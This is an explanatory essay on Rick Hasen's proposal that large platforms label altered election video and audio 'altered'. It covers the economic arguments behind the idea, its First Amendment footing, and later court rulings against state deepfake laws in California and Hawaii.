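# Rick Hasen's proposal to label deepfakes and altered media in elections

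## What did Hasen propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Rick Hasen is an American election law professor at UCLA and the founder of the Election Law Blog. In 2020 he proposed a law requiring large social media platforms and websites to label altered video and audio with the word "altered" while leaving it online. He calls this a truth-in-labeling law. *Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices* (2020), an essay based on a 2019 lecture he gave at Saint Louis University, sets out the idea in detail, and he returned to it in his 2022 book *Cheap Speech*.

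Hasen's proposal covers deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or changed with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. It also covers recordings changed by ordinary editing, such as a clip slowed down until the speaker sounds drunk. "Altered media" is the wider term for both. Hasen would require the site that carries a post to label it (a platform duty). Most of the state laws on election deepfakes that followed put the duty on the person or campaign that makes or distributes the media (a speaker duty), so an argument for one design does not automatically support the other.

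### Cheap speech and the loss of trust

The title of Hasen's book, *Cheap Speech*, comes from Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, who wrote in 1995 about how the internet would change publishing. *Confronting Misinformation in the Age of Cheap Speech*, Kosseff's (2022) review of the book, quotes Volokh's forecast that the new media order would be "much more democratic and diverse" than the old one. Speech would be cheap because almost anyone could afford to distribute it. Hasen keeps that meaning and adds a second, that much of this speech is of low value.

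Few people study policy closely, and political scientists generally assume that voters rely on shortcuts and on intermediaries they trust, such as newspapers. Hasen worries that the internet has weakened those intermediaries. Advertising money that had paid for local reporting moved to Google and Facebook. Hasen cites a 23 percent fall in American journalism jobs between 2008 and 2017, with another 3,000 or so journalists laid off or offered buyouts in the first five months of 2019. Good reporting is still expensive to produce, while a propaganda website that looks just like the local paper's costs very little.

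Hasen accepts that deepfakes will fool some voters, but he worries more that voters will stop believing genuine recordings. He draws on Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, who had argued that the main harm of ordinary online misinformation was that people would come to discount everything they read. Hasen expects better fakes to make this worse, especially among the young. As evidence about the young, he cites a 2018 Gallup poll in which 33 percent of adults under 30 trusted the news media, compared with 53 percent of those 65 and over. The poll measured trust in the news media generally, so it doesn't show whether anyone had stopped believing what they saw on video.

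### The market for lemons

Hasen borrows a model from economics to explain how fakes could make people trust genuine recordings less. George Akerlof published the model in 1970 to show how a used-car market can fail when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons").

Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 and a lemon $4,000, and half the cars for sale are lemons. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $7,000, the average value. Some owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave the market. If only a quarter of the remaining cars are good, offers fall to the new average of $5,500, and more owners of good cars leave. Good cars can disappear from the market this way even when nobody is fooled and buyers act sensibly on what they can see.

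The same reasoning applies to recordings as to cars. A voter who cannot check a damaging clip of a candidate will give it the weight that such clips deserve on average. As plausible fakes multiply, that average drops, and voters give less weight to genuine clips as well as false ones. Hasen argues that if people value all information less because any of it may be false, they will also pay less for reliable news, and reputable organizations will have less reason to produce it. In a talk that UVA Law (2022) recorded that April, he again described the risk that "all information is going to be discounted".

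The label is meant to break the spiral by helping viewers tell altered clips from genuine ones. Hasen compares it to a law that would require used-car sellers to disclose a car's earlier problems. In his account, most of the benefit comes from the unlabeled clips, because viewers who know that platforms mark altered media can be more confident that an unmarked video is genuine. This works only if platforms catch a large share of the altered clips, since viewers will be more likely to believe any that go unlabeled.

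The car comparison is also loose. Someone selling a car usually knows its history or can buy a report on it, whereas a platform would have to find out how a stranger made a clip. A duty on speakers to label their own media fits the comparison better, because the maker of a fake knows that it is fake, although a maker who wants to deceive has a reason to keep quiet. Hasen notes that dealers such as CarMax and cheaper information online have eased the problem for cars, but that no comparable market remedy has appeared for misinformation.

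Guy Charles, another election-law scholar, doubts that Akerlof's model fits voters at all. The buyers in the model want a sound car, but Charles thinks many voters, perhaps most, are not looking for truthful political information and filter what they see by party. If so, better sorting tools will not change much. In *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us from the Scourge*, a reply to several critics of the book, Hasen (2022) concedes that this would make the problem much harder and proposes concentrating on people in the middle who are still open to persuasion. That shrinks the audience the label could help, though in a close election a small audience may be enough to matter.

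### The liar's dividend

When fakes are common, general distrust also helps people caught on genuine recordings, who can call the recordings fake and have some chance of getting away with it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for this advantage.

Hasen's main example is the "Access Hollywood" tape. On October 7, 2016, a month before the presidential election, the *Washington Post* published a 2005 recording of Donald Trump boasting about groping women. Trump publicly admitted making the remarks and apologized. About a year later, according to *New York Times* reporting that Hasen cites, he told a senator and an adviser that the tape was not authentic, and told the senator that he wanted to hire someone to establish whether the voice was his. Hasen notes in a footnote that Trump apparently never made the claim in public. He also doubts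 that people who had followed the story believed the denial, which Trump's public admission had already undermined. Hasen predicts that a future candidate in the same position will be more likely to be believed.

By 2022 Hasen had an example of someone using the excuse publicly. The *Washington Post* had published footage from a documentary about Roger Stone, a longtime Trump ally, which seemed to show Stone's involvement in the events of January 6, 2021, when a crowd stormed the US Capitol. In a talk recorded by UVA Law, Hasen said Stone had responded by calling the clips deepfakes. This example fits the theory better than the Trump case does, but it doesn't show that the tactic works, because Hasen gives no evidence about how many people believed Stone.

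The other half of Hasen's prediction, that convincing fakes would soon be easy to make, has held up well. In 2020 he expected that within a few years a manipulator could make any politician appear to say the words on the "Access Hollywood" tape. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election*, 2026), Feilian Huang and Yujia Liu describe the 2026 midterm campaign as the first in which generative AI was a routine tool of persuasion. They write that party committees aired synthetic videos of opposing candidates.

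### The terms of the 2020 proposal

Hasen would place the labeling duty on "social media platforms and other websites with large numbers of users", but he does not say how many users count as large. He explains a similar size limit in a separate proposal, which would require platforms to remove false statements about when and how to vote. That limit is meant to spare people engaged in personal expression that has little effect on society. The labeling duty would not apply to someone who runs a small forum or to the person who uploads the altered media.

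Covered sites would have to use "the best reasonably available technology" to find and label altered media. Hasen leaves the details of that standard to later regulation, perhaps by the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive business practices. Regulators would weigh a detection tool's cost against how well it works. On its face, the standard requires platforms to use good tools, so a platform that did and still missed a fake would seem to have complied. Hasen conceded in 2020 that the technology could not yet detect the most sophisticated deepfakes, and he hoped that investment would make this possible. He does not specify a penalty for platforms that fail to comply.

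The label is one word, "altered". Hasen chose it over "manipulated", the word used in a 2019 California law, because "manipulated" sounds like an accusation, and a government that attaches accusations to political speech risks a constitutional challenge. Viewers would learn from the label that someone had changed the recording, but not who had done it, why, or which part was false.

Regulators would have to define what counts as an alteration, and Hasen would have them exclude "commercially ordinary cropping and color correction". Other simple edits would count. He points to a clip that the White House press secretary shared in November 2018, in which someone appeared to have sped up the arm of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta, making a tussle over a microphone look like a blow aimed at an intern. Making that clip took no AI, and exposing it took only conventional technology. Hasen regards alteration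 as an objective matter that can be settled by comparing a clip with the original. That works for the Acosta clip, but a deepfake made from scratch has no original, so a platform would have to judge it from the file alone or from other evidence of its origin.

The proposal would give satirical fakes the same label as malicious ones, so neither platforms nor the government would have to decide what counts as satire. Hasen says the label would not interfere with the satire. Courts have since had reason to examine that claim.

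Finally, Hasen's proposed law would not require anyone to remove altered media. People could still create and post altered videos, and a platform that had labeled a video could then remove it, show it to fewer people or promote it. The California law instead put the duty on speakers. It barred people from distributing materially deceptive media of a candidate within 60 days of an election, if they acted with actual malice and intended to hurt the candidate's reputation or deceive voters, unless the media carried a label. The candidate could sue for an injunction or damages.

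In a hypothetical race for governor, an anonymous account posts a video on a large platform ten days before the vote. The video appears to show the candidate Ruth Alder promising donors that she will close the state's rural hospitals, but someone has cloned her voice and used AI to match her lips to it. Under Hasen's proposal, the account has no duty to label the video. The platform's detection software flags the voice, and the platform labels the post "altered." People can still watch and share it. If the software misses the clone, the video circulates unlabeled, and viewers who have come to rely on labels may trust it more than they would have without the law.

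Then one of Alder's supporters crops a real speech to fit a phone screen and brightens the picture, which doesn't require a label. An opponent slows the same speech until she slurs her words, and that version must be labeled. A third person types out a lie about her hospital plan without attaching a video. The proposal doesn't cover that post, because Hasen thinks it far too dangerous to have officials or platforms rule on the truth of political claims in general. Finally, a genuine recording surfaces in which Alder insults her own voters, and she says it is a deepfake. The missing label counts against her claim, which is how the law is supposed to reduce the liar's dividend.

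### The narrower version in *Cheap Speech*

The book keeps most of the 2020 sentence but limits the labels to altered video and audio "of political candidates and elected officials" (p. 97, quoted in Franks 2022, *Who Pays for Cheap Speech?*). Hasen also says in the book that both federal and state governments should pass these laws, whereas in the essay he had argued mainly that the Constitution would probably allow one. Platforms would still have the duty to label, and Kosseff also reads the proposal as a rule for large online platforms and for media showing politicians.

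The added phrase narrows the rule considerably. The 2020 wording would require a platform to label a fabricated video of poll workers stuffing a ballot box, or of a riot outside a polling place. The 2022 wording would not, unless a candidate or an elected official appeared in the video, though such a video could do as much damage to an election as the one of Ruth Alder. The narrower rule also weakens the lemons argument somewhat, since an unmarked clip would be reassuring only if it showed a politician.

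Mary Anne Franks, a law professor then at the University of Miami, objected to the limit for another reason. She cites a 2019 report which found that 96 percent of deepfake videos were pornographic and that all of those featured women. The figure is old, but it described deepfakes at the time Hasen was writing. Franks argues that legislators who act only on political deepfakes reinforce the idea that sexual harms are separate from other harms and matter less. She thinks this also overlooks a harm to democracy, because people use pornographic deepfakes to drive women out of public life. One of her examples is Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who was targeted with a pornographic deepfake in 2018 after criticizing her country's cover-up of child sexual abuse.

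Hasen replied that he did not want readers to take this message from the book, "but the point is a fair one". He had deliberately confined himself to elections, and he did not offer to widen the proposal. Widening it would have met only part of the objection. Franks also argues that labels are a weak remedy where the aim is to humiliate, since a viewer who knows that a sexual video is fake has still seen it. Her argument leads toward laws that punish or remove such material, which Hasen set out to avoid for political speech.

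Hasen appears not to have restated or revised the proposal between 2023 and 2026. The closest he came was the Safeguarding Democracy Project's *24 for '24* (2023), a report from a committee of 24 scholars and practitioners that he chaired at UCLA. None of its 24 recommendations for the 2024 election is a labeling law. The one on AI is for federal agencies to prepare election officials and voters for the risks and to invest in defenses against cyberattacks. Hasen may well have still favored labeling, since the committee was looking for steps that people across the political spectrum could accept in time for 2024. By September 2026, thirty-three states had enacted statutes on AI-generated election content, most of them based on mandatory disclosure, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog.

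## Why does Hasen think a label could survive the First Amendment?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law requiring Facebook to put the word "altered" on a user's video would be compelled speech. Some compelled speech is legal, such as the ingredient lists that food companies have to provide. Hasen argues that his label is legal for similar reasons, and whether a court agreed would depend largely on which of three tests it applied.

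### The three tests

Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means showing that nothing less restrictive would work. Courts apply this test to laws that treat speech differently because of its subject or message. Burniston (2025) explains in *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising* that judges presume such laws unconstitutional and often strike them down. One of Burniston's examples is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), where a town had stricter rules for temporary signs directing people to a nonprofit group's meetings than for ideological signs. The town said it was protecting its appearance and traffic safety, but it lost because it couldn't show that directional signs threatened either more than other signs did.

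The Supreme Court applies a less strict test, called exacting scrutiny, to campaign disclosure rules, such as a requirement to say who paid for an advertisement. The government must show that the rule is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest, such as informing voters.

The Zauderer test is the most lenient. It comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio required such advertisements to mention that clients might still have to pay litigation costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that an advertiser has only a "minimal" constitutional interest in withholding facts about his services. Under the test, a law that makes businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information survives if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

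The test a court applies nearly decides the case because it determines how much the government must prove. Under Zauderer, a state could defend an "altered" label by pointing to the risk that viewers will mistake altered clips for genuine ones. Under strict scrutiny, the state would also have to show that the label was necessary, and a challenger could win by naming a less restrictive alternative, such as a state website that lists known fakes.

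### Why Hasen avoids punishing lies

Hasen assumes that any law on the content of political media would face strict scrutiny or some intermediate test. He thinks the compelling interest is "surprisingly easy" to show, because voters need truthful information, and ways to check it, to choose between candidates. The means are harder to defend, because officials who decide which political claims are true can use that power against their opponents. Hasen's example is Donald Trump, who called news reports he disliked "fake news". An agency under a president like that could declare accurate reporting false.

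The Supreme Court has shared this worry. Xavier Alvarez falsely told a public meeting of a California water district board that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law against false claims to military honors. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down the law, six to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, said the law punished falsity "and nothing more", and that the usual remedy for a lie is a true reply. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a less demanding test and reached the same result. He warned that prosecuting someone for a political lie could change an election's result. Even Justice Alito, who dissented, thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" on matters of public concern.

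Hasen concludes from the three opinions that all nine justices were deeply skeptical of laws against lying in campaigns. Alvarez's lie had nothing to do with a campaign, so these remarks went beyond what the justices had to decide, but lower courts have taken them seriously. Stewart and Littau, in *The Right to Lie with AI?* (2025), describe three rulings between 2014 and 2016 that struck down laws against false campaign statements in Minnesota, Massachusetts and Ohio. The judges generally accepted that fair elections were a compelling interest, but they objected to the means. In Massachusetts, about two weeks before the vote, a candidate sought criminal charges over hostile brochures and announced it at a press conference. No court could have ruled before the election, so the accusation could do damage whether or not it had merit.

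Hasen allows one exception, for laws against messages meant to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states could prohibit such messages. Anyone can look up the location of a polling place, so officials can enforce such a law without making a political judgment. Hasen thinks they can also determine whether someone has altered a video without making one.

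A label also fits *Alvarez* better than a punishment does, because it gives viewers more information and leaves the speaker alone. It differs somewhat from the remedy Kennedy described, in which people choose to answer a lie, because Hasen would require the platform to respond.

### Labels compared with bans

California's 2019 deepfake law, AB 730, had several of the features Hasen wanted to avoid. Legislators wrote it after someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to make her seem drunk. The law required speakers to label a recording if a reasonable person would believe it was authentic and would get a "fundamentally different" impression from it than from the original. It exempted news organizations and "satire or parody".

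Hasen's first objection is that the law is vague. Someone who posts a mocking video can't be sure that a judge will see it as satire, or how the judge will distinguish deceiving voters from trying to persuade them, and so may decide not to post it. He also objects to letting candidates seek injunctions. A court order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, which the Supreme Court has long been hostile to, especially when the speech is political.

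Hasen's uniform label would avoid having to define satire, but it would burden satirists by putting a label on their work, which AB 730 exempted.

Hasen objects to the word "manipulated" in California's label and cites *Cook v. Gralike* (2001) in support. That case concerned a plan to print notes on the ballot beside the names of some congressional candidates, saying that the candidates had "disregarded" or "declined" voters' instructions on term limits. The Supreme Court rejected the plan, partly because the notes were so disparaging. It repeated lower courts' descriptions of the notes, including "pejorative" and "official denunciation".

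The comparison is limited because those notes would have appeared on the ballot itself, where voters would see them while choosing, and because the Court decided the case on the limits of state power over congressional elections rather than on free speech. "Altered" is a milder word than "manipulated", but if platforms mostly attach it to hoaxes, viewers will soon take it as an accusation. Twitter, as a private company, was free to choose the harsher word, and in March 2020 it put an experimental "manipulated" label on a video that Trump had retweeted.

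Rebecca Green, who teaches election law at William & Mary, would go further than a label. Her *Counterfeit Campaign Speech* (2019) proposes making it a crime to knowingly manufacture fake images, audio or other material of a candidate, published within a set number of days before an election, with intent to deceive voters and distort the process. Green sees this as closer to fraud or identity theft than to ordinary lying, because the faker puts words in the candidate's mouth. She doubts that a true reply is enough. A candidate can correct a lie about her record, but a good fake leaves voters with two versions of what the candidate said and no practical way to choose between them.

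Green drew the ban narrowly, hoping it would survive *Alvarez*. It would cover the slowed-down Pelosi video if the target were a candidate and the maker couldn't credibly claim parody, but not a fabricated video of a riot. It would exempt parody and fakes that their makers clearly mark as fake. Green would separate parody from fraud by looking at the maker's intent, as courts already do in defamation and trademark cases.

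Hasen calls his proposal less intrusive than Green's ban, and it is, since nobody would go to jail or have to prove intent. It could also work faster. In the Ruth Alder example, a platform could label the video within hours if its software caught the fake. Under Green's ban, prosecutors would have to identify the anonymous account and prove what its owner meant to do, probably long after the election. But under Hasen's law, the person who made the video would face no legal consequence and could upload another one the next day. Green's ban might deter that person, but candidates could also use accusations as campaign weapons, a risk that troubled the judges in Massachusetts.

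### The label as a consumer disclosure

Hasen's main argument for the label itself rests on Zauderer. Social media platforms are businesses, and he says that "altered" is a fact that can be checked. Platforms would not have to judge why someone changed a clip, and the label would protect consumers and voters from deception. He also says the rule is viewpoint neutral because it would apply equally whichever party a clip helps or hurts.

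The most difficult precedent for Hasen is *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which generally try to dissuade women from having abortions, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. Unlicensed centers had to say they were not licensed medical facilities. The Supreme Court ruled against both requirements. It refused to apply *Zauderer* to the first because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is controversial. The Court also said the law covered too few clinics for its stated purpose, and that California could have informed women itself.

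Hasen argues that the case does not rule out his label, because the justices said they were not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products", and he puts the label in that category. He also cites *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the government could require truthful disclosures in commercial speech if they were factual, uncontroversial and related to the product. Eugene Volokh, whose idea of cheap speech gave Hasen's book its title, had gone further in 2018, reading a line of Supreme Court cases as suggesting that the government may generally be able to make people convey plain facts.

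However, the notice required of unlicensed centers failed even though it stated a simple fact about the centers themselves. California had not shown that the notice was needed, and its wording would have drowned out the centers' own advertisements. A one-word label is much less of a burden, but a state would still need evidence that altered clips were misleading people.

### Is the label commercial, and is it uncontroversial?

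Hasen says in a footnote that political posting does not change the "essentially commercial nature" of companies such as Facebook and Twitter. This is probably the weakest step in his argument. Courts usually decide whether speech is commercial by asking whether it proposes a sale. A newspaper also makes money, but its reporting on a candidate gets full First Amendment protection. The Ohio lawyer in Zauderer was advertising his own services, whereas a platform that shows a stranger's video of a politician isn't advertising anything. A defender of the label could reply that the feed is the platform's product, and that alteration is a fact about its contents, much like an ingredient. That seems reasonable, but Hasen cites no Supreme Court decision that applies Zauderer that broadly.

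In the 2022 talk recorded by UVA Law, Hasen made this argument harder for himself by opposing Florida and Texas laws that would force platforms to carry certain politicians' posts. He said that platforms make editorial decisions about what to include and promote, so the government can't force them to carry a speech, just as it can't force Fox News or the *New York Times* to carry one. A Supreme Court majority took a similar view of platforms' feeds in 2024. Hasen can hold both positions, because adding a word to a post interferes less with a platform's choices than forcing it to carry the post. But if platforms count as editors, the label is harder to treat as a rule about selling things.

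State laws that put the labeling duty on speakers have an even weaker claim to Zauderer than Hasen's proposal, which at least puts it on a business. Burniston argues that the Zauderer test should cover laws requiring labels on AI-generated political advertisements, because the labels state a fact and are meant to prevent deception. But a candidate's attack ad doesn't sell anything, and Burniston doesn't address whether political advertisements are commercial speech.

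The word "uncontroversial" is a problem for both designs because a true statement can still fail this part of the test. California's notice failed it even though the state did offer the services described. A label on a video of a candidate just before an election could easily fail if courts ask whether the subject is controversial, but it has a much better chance if they ask whether the fact itself is in dispute. The Ninth Circuit took the second approach in the Berkeley case, holding that a fact does not become controversial just because someone can connect it to a controversial issue.

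Even on that reading, some labels would cause arguments. A campaign might admit shortening an opponent's speech but insist that the clip was fair, and complain that the word "altered" made it look dishonest. Hasen's exception for ordinary cropping and color correction would settle only the easiest of these disputes. Platforms would also sometimes label a genuine video by mistake, and then the compelled statement would not be factual.

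### The comparison with campaign disclaimers

If a court refused to apply *Zauderer*, the closest precedent might be the requirement that political advertisements name their sponsors. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a conservative nonprofit challenged federal rules that affected its film about Hillary Clinton and the advertisements for it. The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down limits on corporate and union election spending. But it voted eight to one, with Justice Thomas dissenting, to uphold the rules requiring disclaimers in the advertisements and disclosure of who had paid for them.

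The Court applied exacting scrutiny to those rules. Justice Kennedy acknowledged that disclaimers and disclosure can burden speakers, but said they do not prevent anyone from speaking. They also help voters judge a message by telling them who is behind it. The Court rejected the group's argument that the government could demand disclosure only for advertisements that urged people to vote for or against a candidate, or did the equivalent.

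Hasen's 2020 essay cites *Citizens United* in its discussion of deepfakes only for the importance of informed choice among candidates. He applies the case's ruling on disclosure to campaign finance, not to deepfake labels. In that separate part of the essay, he wants anyone who spends above a certain amount on influencing elections through social media to reveal who funds them. One of his examples is a 2010 California ballot measure that would have benefited the utility company PG&E. The company provided almost all of the $46 million spent in favor, its name had to appear on every advertisement, and the measure narrowly lost. Hasen uses the example to show that voters rely on knowing who is behind a message, though the result alone doesn't show how many votes the name changed.

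Stewart and Littau, unlike Hasen, apply the reasoning in *Citizens United* to state laws requiring labels on deepfakes, and conclude that disclosure is the kind of rule most likely to survive. They argue that these labels may be easier to defend than donor disclosure rules, because a label describes the content without exposing anyone's name. Labeling content "altered" therefore avoids a danger the Supreme Court recognized in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, partly because exposure could frighten people away from joining.

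However, a campaign disclaimer only names the sponsor, while an "altered" label comments on whether viewers should believe the message. The comparison also fits a labeling duty on speakers better than it fits Hasen's design, which puts the duty on platforms. Campaign disclaimers apply to people who have chosen to pay for political advertising. A platform that hosts a user's video hasn't made that choice, and it would be labeling someone else's speech.

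### Hasen's doubts in 2022

In the 2020 essay, Hasen wrote confidently that his label would not violate the rules on compelled speech. By April 2022 he was less sure, saying in the UVA Law talk that the labeling requirement "could run into the compelled speech doctrine". He considered the Supreme Court's approach to the First Amendment outmoded and expected it to lead to the wrong conclusion in many such cases.

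In the same talk, Hasen mentioned another threat, *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled that California could not require charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The Court also made exacting scrutiny stricter, so a disclosure rule must now be narrowly tailored to the government's interest, though it need not be the least restrictive option. Hasen was worried about his proposal on disclosing who funds online political ads, not about the deepfake label. The ruling would matter for the label if a state defended the label by comparing it to campaign disclaimers, as Stewart and Littau do. Hasen had already noted in 2020 that Justices Kennedy and Scalia, two strong conservative supporters of campaign disclosure, had left the Court.

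Kosseff, reviewing *Cheap Speech*, thought Hasen had made a reasonable case that the label could survive even strict scrutiny, the most rigorous test, but saw bans on deepfakes as more vulnerable. He reported that Hasen found the Supreme Court's response hard to predict. Hasen ends the book by calling on the Court to adjust how it balances free speech against other interests. Kosseff thought this could be dangerous and was probably unnecessary for proposals as narrow as the label.

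A challenger would have at least two good arguments under strict scrutiny. One, drawn from *NIFLA*, is that the government could publish its own warnings about altered videos instead of making platforms do it. Hasen himself says agencies are free to tell the public what they think is true. The best answer is that most people who see a fake will never visit a government website, while a label reaches them as they watch. A state would need evidence for this, since California did not persuade the Court in 2018 that it had to use the clinics to reach women.

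The other argument is that the law would leave out too much, including small websites and ordinary written lies. Limiting the label to politicians and candidates, as the book does, reduces the burden on speech but makes this problem worse. It also makes strict scrutiny more likely, because the law would single out a political subject. Burniston argues that some deepfake laws should face an easier test because they regulate the manner of speech rather than its message. That argument would fit Hasen's 2020 version better than the book's, because the 2020 version covered altered video and audio on any subject.

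Hasen also doubted that Congress would pass the laws he wanted, and he urged the public and technology workers to press platforms to change voluntarily. Stewart and Littau similarly came to prefer digital watermarks added by AI companies and labels added by platforms. Voluntary labeling raises no compelled-speech problem, but a company can stop at any time.

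## How have courts treated deepfake labeling laws since?

California and Texas passed the first state laws on election deepfakes in 2019, and most others date from 2024 or later. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Twenty-eight required disclosure, and the other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, banned certain deepfakes even if labeled. The later count on Legal Theory Blog was 33.

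Federal trial judges have since ruled against four of these laws, two from California and one each from Hawaii and Montana. None of the four matches Hasen's proposal, and some of the reasons the judges gave would not apply to it.

### Labels as an escape from punishment

Many of the state laws make it illegal to distribute deceptive media about a candidate near an election unless it carries a label. The speaker is responsible for adding the label. Under a Louisiana law from June 2026, for example, certain campaign ads that use AI to depict a candidate falsely must carry a warning. Someone who omits the warning can face a fine of up to $2,000 and two years in prison if the ad damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters. The law doesn't protect candidates for federal office.

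The court rulings are only a limited guide to Hasen's proposal because it would require platforms to label altered media without imposing a ban on speakers. A judge reviewing a typical state law has to consider a ban along with the labeling requirement, and if the ban is vague or overly broad, the court can strike down both.

### The parody of Kamala Harris

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video on X, where his post drew more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in an ad like this should be illegal. On September 17 he signed AB 2839, and Kohls sued the same day. Legislators had introduced the bill in February, before the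 video appeared, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

AB 2839 barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing deceptive election media, starting 120 days before an election. It covered altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record and that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received the media could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label saying it had been manipulated. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as the largest other text, so a label on Kohls's video would have filled the frame.

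Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law on October 2, 2024. In his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), he applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but said the state could rely on replies to false speech and on existing laws such as defamation. He treated the satire label as compelled speech and didn't apply the rules for commercial disclosures because Kohls's parody wasn't commercial. He thought a label that size would fail even a less strict test because it drowned out the video's message.

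Mendez still wrote in the order that labeling requirements could be constitutional if they were narrow enough. He let one stand for audio-only media, which required a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and at intervals of no more than two minutes. He considered that requirement reasonable on its face. A spoken disclosure leaves the rest of the recording audible, while text can cover the picture a viewer is trying to see. Eric Goldman, in his blog post *Court Enjoins California’s Anti-“Political Deepfakes” Law (AB 2839) Because It’s Unconstitutional Censorship*, took the order to suggest that a labeling rule without a ban might have survived.

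Mendez was less accommodating in his final judgment, *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 29, 2025). By then other plaintiffs had joined the case, including the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site. He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. He also found it too vague. California's lawyer had declined to say in court whether the Harris video broke the law.

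This time Mendez struck down the audio rule too. It applied only to candidates' recordings of themselves, and the satire label applied only to humor. If he had kept those two rules and struck down only the ban, candidates and comedians would have had to label their work, while people spreading deliberate hoaxes would not. Mendez contrasted this with "broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled as a general matter". He didn't say such a law would be constitutional, but Hasen's uniform label would at least avoid the mismatch.

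Another part of the judgment is worse for Hasen's proposal. The plaintiffs' expert said that Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, and X's chatbot, Grok, already flag misleading content. California's expert answered that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too quickly for governments to counter. Mendez held that the state had not produced substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail. On this reasoning, mandatory labeling becomes harder to justify as platforms do more labeling voluntarily.

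Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had rejected this kind of argument after the 2024 order. Like Rebecca Green, he thought a true reply could not undo a deepfake's effect, and he told the Los Angeles Times that disclosure was the least restrictive remedy. His argument seems persuasive for a convincing fake released days before a vote, but a state would need evidence that a mandatory label works better than a user's correction.

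### Does a label ruin the joke?

Hasen had said a label would not interfere with satire, but Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody or satire "would kill the joke".

Much of the disagreement is about size. A platform could put the word "altered" below a video without covering any of the picture. Mendez cited a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision against a San Francisco rule that would have required a warning to fill 20 percent of an advertisement, and Hasen's tag would need far less space. The wording also matters, because AB 2839 made satirists state that their own work "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", which explains the joke. Hasen's tag would come from the platform and wouldn't mention satire.

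A smaller label answers only part of the objection. Mendez also wrote that forcing a humorist to add any words imposes on creative expression. Some satire depends on looking real for a moment. If a comedian clones Ruth Alder's voice and has her proudly cut the ribbon on a boarded-up hospital, a label could give the joke away before viewers catch on.

Kohls's video is weak evidence that labels ruin satire, since he had called it a parody in the title and it still found an enormous audience. He objected to a label that the state imposed and that hid his work. Hasen's claim is therefore too strong, but a small tag would probably do little harm to most political satire. The platform would also have a more direct compelled-speech claim than the video's creator, because the government would be requiring the platform to speak.

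### Hawaii and Montana

In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. The law made it illegal to distribute deceptive AI-generated political advertisements in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. It applied from February of each election year until the general election and carried criminal and civil penalties. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a label could protect the distributor, but a label on a video had to follow the same size rule as California's. Anyone who had edited existing media also had to cite the original.

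Park applied strict scrutiny. She found that the law reached well beyond defamation and fraud because it punished speech that merely risked harm. Hawaii didn't dispute that less restrictive alternatives existed and argued only that they would be less effective. Its own expert agreed that teaching people to recognize deepfakes would help, but said this would take more resources than a ban. Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also found the law vague, since speakers had to guess how much risk an official would see in their work.

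The vagueness finding doesn't apply to Hasen's proposal, because a platform would only have to decide whether someone had altered a clip, not whether the clip might hurt a candidate. The argument about alternatives is a threat to the proposal, because a state can always run an education campaign, and a judge who accepts that as a sufficient substitute could strike down almost any labeling law. Hasen's best reply is that his law would suppress much less speech than Hawaii's did, so replacing it with an alternative would protect less speech.

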